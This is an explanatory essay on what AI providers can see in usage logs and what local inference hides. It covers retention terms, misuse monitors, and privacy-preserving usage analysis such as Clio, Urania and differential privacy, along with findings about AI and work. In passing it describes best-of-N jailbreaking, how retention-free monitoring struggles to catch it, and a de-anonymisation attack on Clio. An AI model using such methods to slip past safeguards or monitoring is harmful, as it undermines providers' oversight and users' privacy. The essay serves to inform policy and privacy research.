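# What society can no longer see when AI runs outside providers' servers

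## What can an AI provider see, and what disappears when the model runs elsewhere?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on text. Running the trained model to produce an answer is a separate step called inference, which requires only the weights and powerful enough hardware. Most people never have a copy of the weights. They type into a website or an app, which sends the text to a data centre, where a company runs the model and sends back an answer. That company is the provider, and its record of requests, answers and account details is the provider log.

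Companies keep these logs to bill customers, fix faults and catch abuse. Much of what the public knows about how people use AI also comes from them, because one company may hold millions of conversations in a single format and can publish totals. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. Running such an open-weight model on hardware you control is called local inference, and it doesn't involve a provider. The conversation may well be saved on the user's disk, but it never becomes part of a larger collection, and it can take place without anyone else knowing.

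### One request, from keyboard to answer

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot for yesterday's euro exchange rate and a polite letter about an unpaid invoice. The app sends the request to the provider over an encrypted connection, along with the earlier turns of the conversation and any attached file. Encryption protects this text from eavesdroppers on the way, but the provider's server has to decrypt it because the model ordinarily needs readable text. Olejnik, in *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk*, warns that smaller platforms may also relay the text through several more services, where the user cannot track it.

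When a request arrives, the server has the time, the account and the network address, which usually reveals a rough location. The account is linked to a name or an email address and, for paying users, to billing details. OpenAI calls this kind of information "system data" in the terms for its API (application programming interface, the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to a model). System data includes account details, billing, usage statistics and other metadata, but not the content of the conversation. Contracts that forbid a provider to keep content generally don't restrict system data.

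Automatic classifiers check the text for signs of misuse, and the model runs. Finding the exchange rate requires a web search, so a query goes to a search service, which may keep its own records. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google stores queries derived from users' prompts for up to three days when a model uses Google Search, and stores prompts and outputs for thirty days when it uses Google Maps. Customers who use these features cannot turn off the storage. If the model calls an outside company's tool, that company's retention policy governs whatever data it receives.

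After the answer goes back to the bookkeeper, the log entry stays with the provider. By default, OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for the API may hold prompts, responses and classifier results for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless the law or the enforcement of its usage policy requires keeping them longer. For Anthropic's most capable models, *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default no employee can open a retained conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as when a classifier has flagged the content.

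No provider log shows whether the bookkeeper sent the letter, or whether the client paid.

### Six places to run a model

The bookkeeper's chatbot is the simple case because one company trained the model, runs it, and owns the app. In other cases, different companies fill these roles. For instance, a business that builds an application on another company's model can log what its users type, regardless of what the provider does.

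| Where the model runs | Who has the means to read the text | Who could count the requests | Who could publish findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chat service | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| The developer's own API | The developer; the business whose application sent the request | The developer; that business | Either, about its own traffic |
| Another company's cloud | The cloud company; the business customer; the developer under some terms | The cloud company; the business customer | Mainly the cloud company |
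| A third party hosting an open-weight model | The host; any routing service in between | The host; the routing service | The host or the routing service, but not the developer |
| A firm's private server | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| A laptop or phone | The user | The user; the app's maker, if the app sends automatic reports (telemetry) | Nobody, unless users hand over their conversations or the app's maker has counts |

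A firm with a private server could study its own staff's conversations and publish the result, but it has little reason to, and the result would describe only that firm. When the model runs on a laptop, even that possibility is gone. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, observes that outsiders cannot monitor local AI at all without hacking into the machine. An open-weight model in a data centre at least needs investment and a physical site, which give an overseer something to look at. A model on a laptop needs neither, nor does it need a constant internet connection. Quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits so that they take up less memory, lets consumer hardware run fairly large models.

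An application can run on a laptop while the model it uses runs on a server elsewhere. The usual example is a coding agent, a program that writes and changes software on a user's behalf. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, runs on the programmer's machine and executes commands there, but its model does not run there. Anthropic states in its documentation that Claude Code sends all user prompts and model outputs over the network. The provider therefore receives that text, including any parts of the programmer's files that the agent passes to the model.

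The programmer's employer may also be able to see some of this activity. A firm can set Claude Code to report session counts and prompt events to the firm's own monitoring system. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention* terms, an organisation may also be able to get transcripts of sessions on users' machines through a compliance service, which stores them for six years by default. Some applications run models both on the device and on servers. Chrome for Developers, Google's guidance for people who build websites, presents on-device models as an addition to an existing server-side setup. Some features of an app may therefore leave a full record with the provider while others leave none.

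Use of an open-weight model can still be logged when a company hosts it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied the market for hosted open-weight models through AI Ping, a service that routes requests to competing hosts. AI Ping listed 29 hosting companies, 24 of which offered at least one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When a request goes to a host other than DeepSeek, DeepSeek doesn't see it, but both the host and the router can log it.

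AI Ping's logs recorded the model, the host, the timing, the number of tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) and sometimes a label for the task. That was enough for Li and colleagues to report that the five largest of 16 model families received 87.4% of those families' requests in the last quarter of 2025. They withheld the raw counts because the logs contained customers' sensitive traces, and they present the figures as a sample, not as market shares. Knowledge about hosted open-weight use is therefore scattered among companies that most people have never heard of, and each decides what to release. Some hosts keep little to release; Google Cloud, for example, says that prompt logging is off by default for the open models it hosts.

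### When the server keeps less

Providers can also lose sight of how people use models on their own servers. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer some business customers zero data retention, which means the provider stores neither the prompt nor the response once it has returned the answer. There are exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may hold flagged conversations for up to two years. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) exempts, in a footnote, images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires the company to report such material. Providers also need usage figures for billing. They can therefore still count requests, but apart from flagged material, they cannot later find out what those requests were about.

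Google Cloud generally logs less. For most of its own Gemini models, it logs only prompts that a classifier finds suspicious and keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default. For the most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models that it resells, it logs every prompt and response and keeps them for up to 30 days, unless the model's developer has approved an exemption.

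These terms changed a good deal during 2026 because some misuse is only visible over time. In June Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, even from customers who had zero-retention contracts. Anthropic gave the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. A monitor that discards each request before the next one arrives will have trouble detecting this. But *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not accept the storage, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use. OpenAI previewed a compromise called Private Safety Processing in August, and Anthropic announced its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1.

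Both compromises keep a record of conversations but take control of it away from the provider. The text can be kept in the customer's own cloud storage. OpenAI has also developed an option that keeps the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated monitors search the stored conversations for patterns. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but see none of the content. In the approach described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, alerts go to the customer, whose own staff review them.

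Even when the stored copy is encrypted, the server handles readable text during inference. Confidential computing can reduce this exposure by isolating part of a processor so that even the machine's operator cannot look inside. Remote attestation adds cryptographic evidence of which software is running there. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues for using such tools in cloud inference and lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the difficulties.

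Monitors built to catch attackers don't give the public a broader picture of how AI is used. A signal with a category and a severity may expose a hacking campaign, but an economist can't use it to count the hospitals that draft discharge letters with AI. The same systems could perhaps produce such totals if customers agreed, but they aren't used for that purpose.

The loss is also uneven across customers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, zero retention never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and Anthropic also excludes its consumer plans. The text that providers don't retain comes from businesses, probably regulated ones in particular, so the remaining logs overrepresent everyone else.

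Cloud resale affects which company holds the log. Amazon sells access to many developers' models through Bedrock. It earlier promised, in AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, that developers could not access the accounts where their models ran. By June 2026, that promise had an exception. The security analysts at Securosis pointed out that customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they agreed to share prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention* as of late November, Amazon now keeps the text from Fable models itself instead, for up to 30 days, and may review it. Anthropic does not receive it.

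Google Cloud, by contrast, still requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share that data with Anthropic. If two firms ask Fable 5 the same question, one through Amazon and one through Google, Anthropic will have access only to the conversation through Google.

### Seeing and stopping

Sokhansanj lists monitoring, safety guardrails and pricing as powers that a company has because it runs the model centrally. Local inference removes all three, but on a server a company can easily have one without another. Under zero retention, a classifier can block a dangerous request, but the provider has no text to study afterwards. A company with a complete log may discover in March that its model helped with a fraud in January, too late to prevent it. If phones sent daily totals of AI use to a statistics office, the office could measure local inference without being able to block any requests.

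## How are private conversations turned into public statistics?

AI providers have conversations on their own servers that show how people use their AI, but there are too many for any staff to read. Reading them would also be objectionable, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and relatives, and some of what they write would distress a reviewer. Providers have a commercial reason not to publish a breakdown of usage, since it would show competitors who their customers are.

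To analyze usage, several companies now have a language model read and sort a large sample of logged conversations. The companies publish only totals and shares. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described Anthropic's system in unusual detail, including most of the prompts. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, but most researchers still call it Clio.

### One letter's way through Clio

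We can give the bookkeeper with the unpaid invoice an invented name, Petra Holm, and a job at a joinery with nine staff. She tells Claude that the Hotel Svea in Falun owes the joinery 4,300 euros, the payment is six weeks late, and the hotel's owner is going through a divorce. She asks for yesterday's exchange rate and then for a firm but kind letter.

Petra's conversation first has to get into the sample. To study general use, Anthropic randomly sampled one million conversations from eight days in October 2024. The sample covered only the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, so her letter would have been left out if she had used a business account. Analysts can also sample Claude's individual replies and then keep one transcript per conversation. That method favours long conversations, because one with forty replies has forty chances of selection.

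A small, cheap model then reads the transcript and answers a list of questions about it, which Anthropic calls facets. Facets include the user's overall request and the language. Ordinary software handles simple facets such as the number of turns. For open-ended questions, the prompt limits answers to two sentences and forbids names, places, phone numbers and all other proper nouns. Petra's conversation might be summarized as "The user asked for a polite letter requesting payment of an overdue invoice." This leaves out the hotel, the sum and the divorce. It may also leave out the exchange rate, because the conversation gets only one summary of its request. Tamkin and colleagues checked summaries by hand and found that the main fault was missing requests in long conversations on several topics.

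Next, Clio looks for similar conversations. An embedding model turns the summary into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning. These numbers work like the coordinates of a point, and summaries with similar meanings get nearby points. For example, "The user wanted to remind a client about a late payment" lands close to Petra's summary even though the two share few words.

An algorithm called k-means divides the points into k groups, where the analyst picks k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups barely change. Clio may use thousands of groups. Anthropic doesn't publish the exact number, because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated traffic they can send before it forms a group of its own.

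Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It checks the number of accounts because one person can hold hundreds of conversations on a single subject. If Petra's summary were in a cluster with 180 others about late payments, from nearly as many people, Clio would keep the cluster. It might discard a question about repairing an unusual church organ at this point.

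A larger model then names and describes the cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside, and writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that fit the first set but not the second. The name here could be "Draft payment reminders for unpaid invoices", which keeps none of Petra's own wording.

Another prompt has a model rate each cluster's name and description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify a person or a small group, 2 means it could identify a particular company or community, and 3 means it might narrow things down to a few thousand people. Clio removes clusters that score below 3, which should include one called "Write to hotels in Falun about debts".

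Thousands of cluster names are still too many to take in, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It groups similar names, has a model propose broader headings for each group, merges duplicate headings, and assigns every cluster to the heading that fits best. It then repeats the process on the headings. The number of entries shrinks by about the same factor from one level to the next. To get from 1,000 clusters to 10 top categories in three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)<sup>1/2</sup>, or one tenth, so the middle level has 100 headings. Petra's cluster might fall under "Write business correspondence" and, above that, under a general category for business writing. In a sample of one million, the letter adds one ten-thousandth of a percentage point to that category's share.

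Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations this way would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the first reading. Anthropic's safety staff use a different version of the system, which leaves out the minimum sizes and the privacy check and can link results back to accounts.

### How Anthropic tested it in 2024

Nobody knew the true distribution of topics among Claude's users, so Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on generated conversations whose topics they already knew. They listed 20 broad topics, such as financial planning. Claude split each into narrower topics, wrote opening messages in 15 languages and various tones, and continued the conversations, producing 19,476 chats. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without being given the topics, and a model then matched each cluster to one of the 20. This placed 94% of the chats under the right topic,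 compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language, but it fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, probably in part because Claude was evasive when writing and sorting them.

The 94% comes from a fairly easy test, in which Claude models wrote each chat from a single topic and Claude models also sorted the chats. Real conversations are messier, and the checks on them were smaller. Reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. They also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

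Tamkin and colleagues had an automated auditor score 5,000 real conversations for privacy at three stages, using the same five-point scale. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2, which means they contained private information. No cluster description scored 3 or below. The auditor was itself a Claude model, and it was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained planted private details. The audit measured how often private details slip through by accident, but didn't test whether someone could extract them deliberately.

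### Continuous sampling and outside researchers

The 2024 tests used Claude 3 models, when most use of Claude was conversation. By June 2026, when Anthropic published a new edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies on how people use Claude, much of the use had shifted to long tasks that Claude carries out as an agent. Earlier editions each relied on a sample from seven days. The new one samples conversations every day and can track usage by the hour, so it can capture short events. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample from May would have missed this spike.

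The June edition also added a classifier that labels the main thing each conversation produced, such as an explanation, an email or an app. It has more than 30 categories and identified a product in 93% of conversations outside Claude Code. The data would now include the type and time of day of Petra's letter as well as its topic.

Until 2026, only Anthropic's staff chose the questions. Anthropic (2026) then reported on a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations. The outside researchers received cluster descriptions and counts but never saw the conversations. They developed their questions on WildChat, a collection of about a million chats that anyone can read. Some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users, whose use is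 less casual. Such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody checks the categories against the conversations.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which researchers ask a model for each user's attitude to running. The model will always supply one, and may infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sedentary activities. The problem is worse for questions about harm, because Clio's prompts favour cluster names that describe harmful behaviour clearly, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". The accuracy figures from 2024 apply to the topics of conversations, not to judgments about a model's behaviour or a user's mood.

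Cluster sizes are also less reliable than they look. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and one topic may be split across several clusters because the model phrased its summaries differently. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into categories chosen beforehand and using clusters to see what each category contains.

### Categories chosen beforehand

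OpenAI took that approach from the start. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) ran five automated classifiers, each a prompt to a language model, over a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. They labelled, among other things, whether a message concerned work, its topic, what the user wanted from the exchange, and how it related to common job tasks. For Petra, the output would be a row of labels such as "work-related" and "Writing". The method has no step for finding groups that nobody had thought of.

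The privacy measures resemble Clio's. According to a summary by Harvard, where one of the paper's economists works, software removed identifying details before the classifiers ran, and no one on the research team saw the content of any message. For some comparisons between groups of users, the researchers used a data clean room, a closed computing environment where they could run queries but see only totals. According to UNU, the United Nations University, the clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. UNU also reports that the sample excluded business and education accounts, people under 18, and anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in. The sample's exact size is unclear from outside, since the Harvard summary gives about 1.1 million conversations and OpenAI's announcement gives 1.5 million.

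Microsoft has studied its Copilot chatbot in both ways. An early study, cited by Tamkin and colleagues, analysed 80,000 conversations with Bing Copilot and identified 25 broad categories of use. Later, Microsoft researchers mapped Copilot chats to the work activities in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. They classified the user's goal separately from the chatbot's action. Petra's goal is to collect a debt, while Copilot's action would be writing. Recording only one of the two would change which jobs AI appears to affect.

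Fixed categories make figures from March and September comparable, because both measure the same thing. Economists can also match Microsoft's work-activity categories to existing statistics on jobs and wages. But a use that nobody anticipated goes into the closest category, even if it fits poorly, or into "other". Clio's designers wanted to find such uses and accepted less precise numbers to do so.

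### Why Clio's protections are not a guarantee

Clio has several layers of protection, and Tamkin and colleagues rely on the low chance that a private detail gets past all of them. They tested this but couldn't prove it. A language model writes each cluster description as free text, which could in principle include anything in the summaries. Whether private details appear depends on how well the model follows its instructions, and the next version may behave differently.

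Minimum sizes don't guarantee privacy either. Suppose a table reports that in a cluster of 100 conversations, 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, but omits the high-frustration category because it is too small. Readers can still work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic gives this example, and considers such a result harmful only if it leads to information about an identifiable person.

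In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could learn a person's disease from Clio's published cluster descriptions. They built a local copy of Clio and filled it with 1,000 WildChat chats, plus invented medical conversations as targets. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. When Clio ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models, the attack gave an answer for 65% of the targets, and nearly all of those answers were right. With Claude models, it gave an answer for 17%, and all of those were right.

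The attack is less effective on larger datasets. In a further test with Claude models and 100,000 chats, it succeeded for only 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. It would be harder still in practice, because Anthropic publishes a sample's dates only after the study, and the target's conversation and the attacker's would all have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic. Anthropic considers the attack possible but far more effort than the reward would justify. It also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks with the data from the 2026 pilot, and the team could not identify any users.

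Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit left out the attacker they have in mind, someone who knows a study's design before it runs. Outside researchers, or people they talk to, may have this knowledge, and their number grows as Anthropic invites more researchers in. Kairouz works at Google and helped to develop a rival method, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Petra has little to fear from Clio in practice, but there is no figure for the most that a published Clio table could reveal about her.

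### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy provides such a figure. It adds random noise while computing the results, so that the published output would be almost as likely if any one conversation had been left out. A reader then can't learn much about that conversation from the output, whatever else they know.

Formally, let $M$ be the procedure that turns a set of conversations into a publication, and let $x$ and $x'$ be two sets that are the same except that one of them contains one extra conversation. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible publications,

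$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the odds, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. If $\delta$ is zero, one conversation can multiply the chance of a result by at most $e^\varepsilon$, which is about 2.7 when $\varepsilon = 1$. A report with a 2% chance of mentioning late-paying hotels without Petra's conversation would then have at most a 5.4% chance with it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the maximum would be 2.2%.

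A simple count shows how noise achieves this. Suppose a cluster contains 181 conversations, or 180 without Petra's. Before publishing the count, the company adds a random whole number $n$, chosen with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|n|}$, so large errors are rare. If the published count is 183, the noise must be 2 with Petra's conversation included and 3 without it. Noise of 2 is exactly $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely as noise of 3. For any other published count, the two probabilities also differ by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, in one direction or the other. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise is zero almost half the time and rarely exceeds five, so the published count usually stays close to 181.

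### Urania, and how much detail it loses

Free text is harder to protect than a count, because you can't add a random number to a sentence. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research, avoids this problem by never giving the conversations to the model that writes the cluster descriptions. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a later method of the same type, describes *Urania* as a differentially private version of Clio.

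Urania begins as Clio does, with summaries and vectors. It first adds noise when placing the cluster centres, because a single unusual conversation could otherwise pull a centre towards itself. It adds noise again when counting the conversations in each cluster, and drops clusters whose noisy count is too low. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model then picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of around 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. Only these go to the model that writes the description. Because they are already protected, the description can't weaken the privacy guarantee, even if the model follows its instructions badly. For Petra's cluster, the keywords might be "invoice, email, business, payment, client".

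The $\varepsilon$ values of the separate steps add up. Liu and colleagues varied the values for the centres and the keywords, and used a value of 1 each for cluster sizes and for drawing up the keyword list. They ran Urania and a simplified Clio without noise on a public set of chatbot conversations, then measured what share of the topics in the simplified Clio's summaries Urania also captured.

| Privacy setting | ε for cluster centres | ε for keywords | Total ε | Share of topics captured |
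|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | none | none | no limit | 0.907 |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 |

Writing descriptions from keywords does little damage by itself, as the first row shows. Most of the damage comes from the noise. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the clustering step, which finds fewer usable centres as the noise grows and puts many of them where there are hardly any conversations. They couldn't tell which topics disappear first. Some clusters can also be spurious, because Urania gives random keywords to any empty cluster that passes the size test by luck.

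The descriptions also become vaguer. For example, when a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", perhaps because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list. When a language model compared pairs of summaries, it chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. Liu and colleagues suspect that the broader wording only looked more comprehensive and that human judges would notice the loss of detail. In separate scoring, both methods averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so neither summarised individual conversations well.

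The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With a total $\varepsilon$ of 5, one conversation may change the odds of a given publication by a factor of up to 148. With 17, the factor is about 24 million, so the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing. These are worst cases, and actual leakage is probably far smaller. In a test with 100 invented conversations, Liu and colleagues tried to detect from the output whether one sensitive conversation had been included. They scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But the attack was crude and did poorly against both, so the test is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could detect.

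The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, and most people have many. If Petra has ten conversations in the sample, the bound for all of them together has ten times the $\varepsilon$. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work.

Google has since used Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to conversations in which people asked Nano Banana, Google's image model, to make or edit pictures. The loss of detail may be acceptable when studying broad trends in a popular product, but Clio looks better for finding a new and still rare use, partly because its privacy protection is weaker.

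### The text has to be in one place

Urania protects Petra from the readers of a published table, but not from the company that compiles it, which needs her conversation before it can add noise. Liu and colleagues list centralised collection among the risks their method doesn't address. The user's own device can add the noise before any data leaves it, but the resulting statistics are considerably less accurate.

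Clio, OpenAI's classifiers, the Copilot studies and Urania all start from stored, readable text that one company controls. Clustering also needs all the summaries in one place, because the algorithm can find each cluster's centre only by comparing many of them. In Anthropic's pilot, the raw data and all the computation stayed on Anthropic's servers, and the outside researchers depended on the company to run their queries.

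The store of conversations also has to be large. If Petra's employer had a private server, it could run a copy of Clio over the staff's conversations for a few cents. But with nine users, hardly any cluster would reach a sensible minimum size, and publishing the smaller ones would expose the staff. Adding noise also requires large counts, because an error of five hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but makes a count of four useless.

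If ten thousand bookkeepers switch from a provider's model to models on their laptops to write letters, the provider's next usage analysis will leave out those letters, but its percentages will still add up to 100.

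## What have usage logs shown about work and the economy?

The Washington digital-rights group CDT (2024) complained that AI companies gave outsiders no information about how people used their products. Policymakers therefore couldn't tell which harms were common and which were only possible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now publish usage figures. Many of these figures are about work, which economists had already sorted into detailed categories.

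### From a letter to a job task

Labour economists often treat an occupation as a set of tasks and ask which of them a machine could do. The O*NET catalogue lists such tasks for around 800 occupations. To turn a conversation into labour data, a company has to decide which of these tasks the conversation resembles.

Google described its procedure in July 2026 in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April. If Petra Holm had asked Google's Gemini for her letter to the hotel, software would have removed names and contact details, and a classifier would have marked the conversation as work. The system would then have summarised the conversation and grouped it with similar ones, much as Clio does, keeping only clusters with at least ten users. A model labels each remaining cluster, then works down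 the official classification from broad groups of occupations to single occupations and their tasks.

Petra's letter could easily be classified under debt collectors, who also write to customers about overdue bills, although she is a bookkeeper. The procedure identifies what someone is doing, then uses the catalogue to match that task to an occupation. Anthropic's figures have the same limitation. When Anthropic linked a survey to usage data in 2026, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks only 4% of sessions. A low figure for management tasks therefore doesn't mean few managers use Claude.

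### Two million records from one week

In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million API records, all from November 13 to 20, 2025. Earlier editions had recorded the task and whether the user handed it over (automation) or worked on it with Claude (augmentation). This edition added measures of complexity, skill, purpose, autonomy and success, all of which Claude estimated from the transcripts.

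Complexity is measured mostly by how long a person would need to do the task alone and how long with Claude. For skill, Claude estimates how many years of schooling it takes to understand the prompt and the answer, and whether the user could have done the task alone. Autonomy is how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. It differs from automation. For example, someone who asks for a translation hands over the whole task but few decisions.

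| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated time for a person alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Estimated time for a person with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Work-related | 46% | 74% |
| Automation | 45% | about 75% |
| Successful, in Claude's judgment | 67% | 49% |

Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up a third of Claude.ai conversations and nearly half of API traffic. Correcting errors in software was the most common task on both. Claude did worse on harder work. It judged 61% of software development requests successful, compared with 78% of requests for help with everyday life.

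Claude estimated both figures in the first two rows of the table, which together imply that it makes people twelve times as fast. Nobody timed the work, and Claude also judged that a third of the Claude.ai tasks failed. Anthropic checked its new classifiers against a human researcher's ratings on a small set of conversations that it had permission to read because the users had sent feedback. It calls the measures "directionally accurate", so they are better for comparing groups than for measuring any one of them. The API success rate is especially doubtful because API requests aren't linked to earlier ones. Claude judges a single request and answer, which may come from the middle of a longer job.

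### What changes from one edition to the next

Trends in these data can reverse quickly. The share of Claude.ai conversations in which users simply gave Claude a task to complete rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated how fast automation was growing. Between the August and November measurements, it had also changed the model that classifies conversations, though it says such changes usually have modest effects. In the January edition, Anthropic estimated that US states would reach equal usage per person in two to five years. With another three months of data, it raised the estimate to five to nine years.

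In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai conversations between February 5 and 12, down from 24% in November. Almost all the tasks had appeared in earlier samples, so the drop doesn't show that people were discovering new uses. Programmers were moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which Anthropic counts as API traffic, and new, more casual users were signing up. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break.

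Claude Code also affects the API count because it splits a programming job into many small requests, each of which gets its own task label. A change in how the software divides up its work can therefore look like a change in what people use it for.

The June edition's daily samples let Anthropic track how use varied by day and hour. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. These patterns match what we already know about people's routines, which is some evidence that the classifiers work.

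In the same edition, 17% of conversations in chat and Cowork, an agent for work other than programming, produced explanations, 15% produced documents and reports, and 11% produced guidance. Claude Code users gave Claude an average of 0.37 points more autonomy than chat and Cowork users did. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. The gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only conversations with its Sonnet models, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain it.

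A typical chat that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. As people delegate more, logs contain more text from the model and less from the user, which probably makes it harder to tell what the user wanted or thought of the result.

### Different companies, different customers

OpenAI's first large study, by Chatterji and colleagues, shows a very different pattern of AI use. Its sample ran from May 2024 to July 2025, and only 30% of consumer use was work-related, according to Tech Digest. Information-seeking, practical guidance and writing made up 77% of conversations. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that programming accounted for just 4%. Programming is the main use in Anthropic's figures, so how common it appears depends on which company's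 data one has.

| Product | Period | Work-related share | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | May 2024 – July 2025 | 30% | Business and education accounts |
| Claude.ai | November 13–20, 2025 | 46% | Business accounts |
| Claude API | November 13–20, 2025 | 74% | Requests through other companies' clouds |
| Gemini app and Google's AI Mode | April 6–19, 2026 | 14% | Paid API use, Google Workspace and other products |

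OpenAI has since begun publishing regular updates. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the work-related share of consumer ChatGPT messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. This doesn't show that people used AI less at work, because employees' conversations leave the sample when their employer buys them business accounts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that consumer data understate workplace use, because they also exclude Codex, the company's coding agent. In the first study, technical help fell from 12% of messages to around 5%, and OpenAI attributed the fall in coding help to developers switching to the API and to agents.

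OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026 but still excludes business accounts and Codex. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, gives figures by country. People were more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to ask ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task. Outside work, they mostly asked for information.

In the largest sample, from Google, Iscenko and colleagues found AI use in 68% of occupations, which together account for about 88% of US employment. But in the median occupation with any use, people used AI for only 21% of tasks. In complex mental work, such as design or testing hypotheses, fewer than 10% of conversations were attempts to automate a task from start to finish. Iscenko and colleagues say they found no evidence that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale.

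That conclusion depends heavily on what they left out. For this study, Google had no access to the content of paid API requests, including those from firms that use Google Cloud, and a firm that automates its paperwork would probably do so through an API. In Anthropic's November sample, three quarters of API records were automated. TechInformed warns that the two companies define automation differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Even if the definitions matched, Google's study would be weak evidence about automation inside firms, and Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that it may under-represent professional use by enterprises.

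They also suggest that AI could be worth about $100 billion a year in unpaid household work in the US. The estimate assumes that AI saves people 30 minutes a week, which usage logs can't show.

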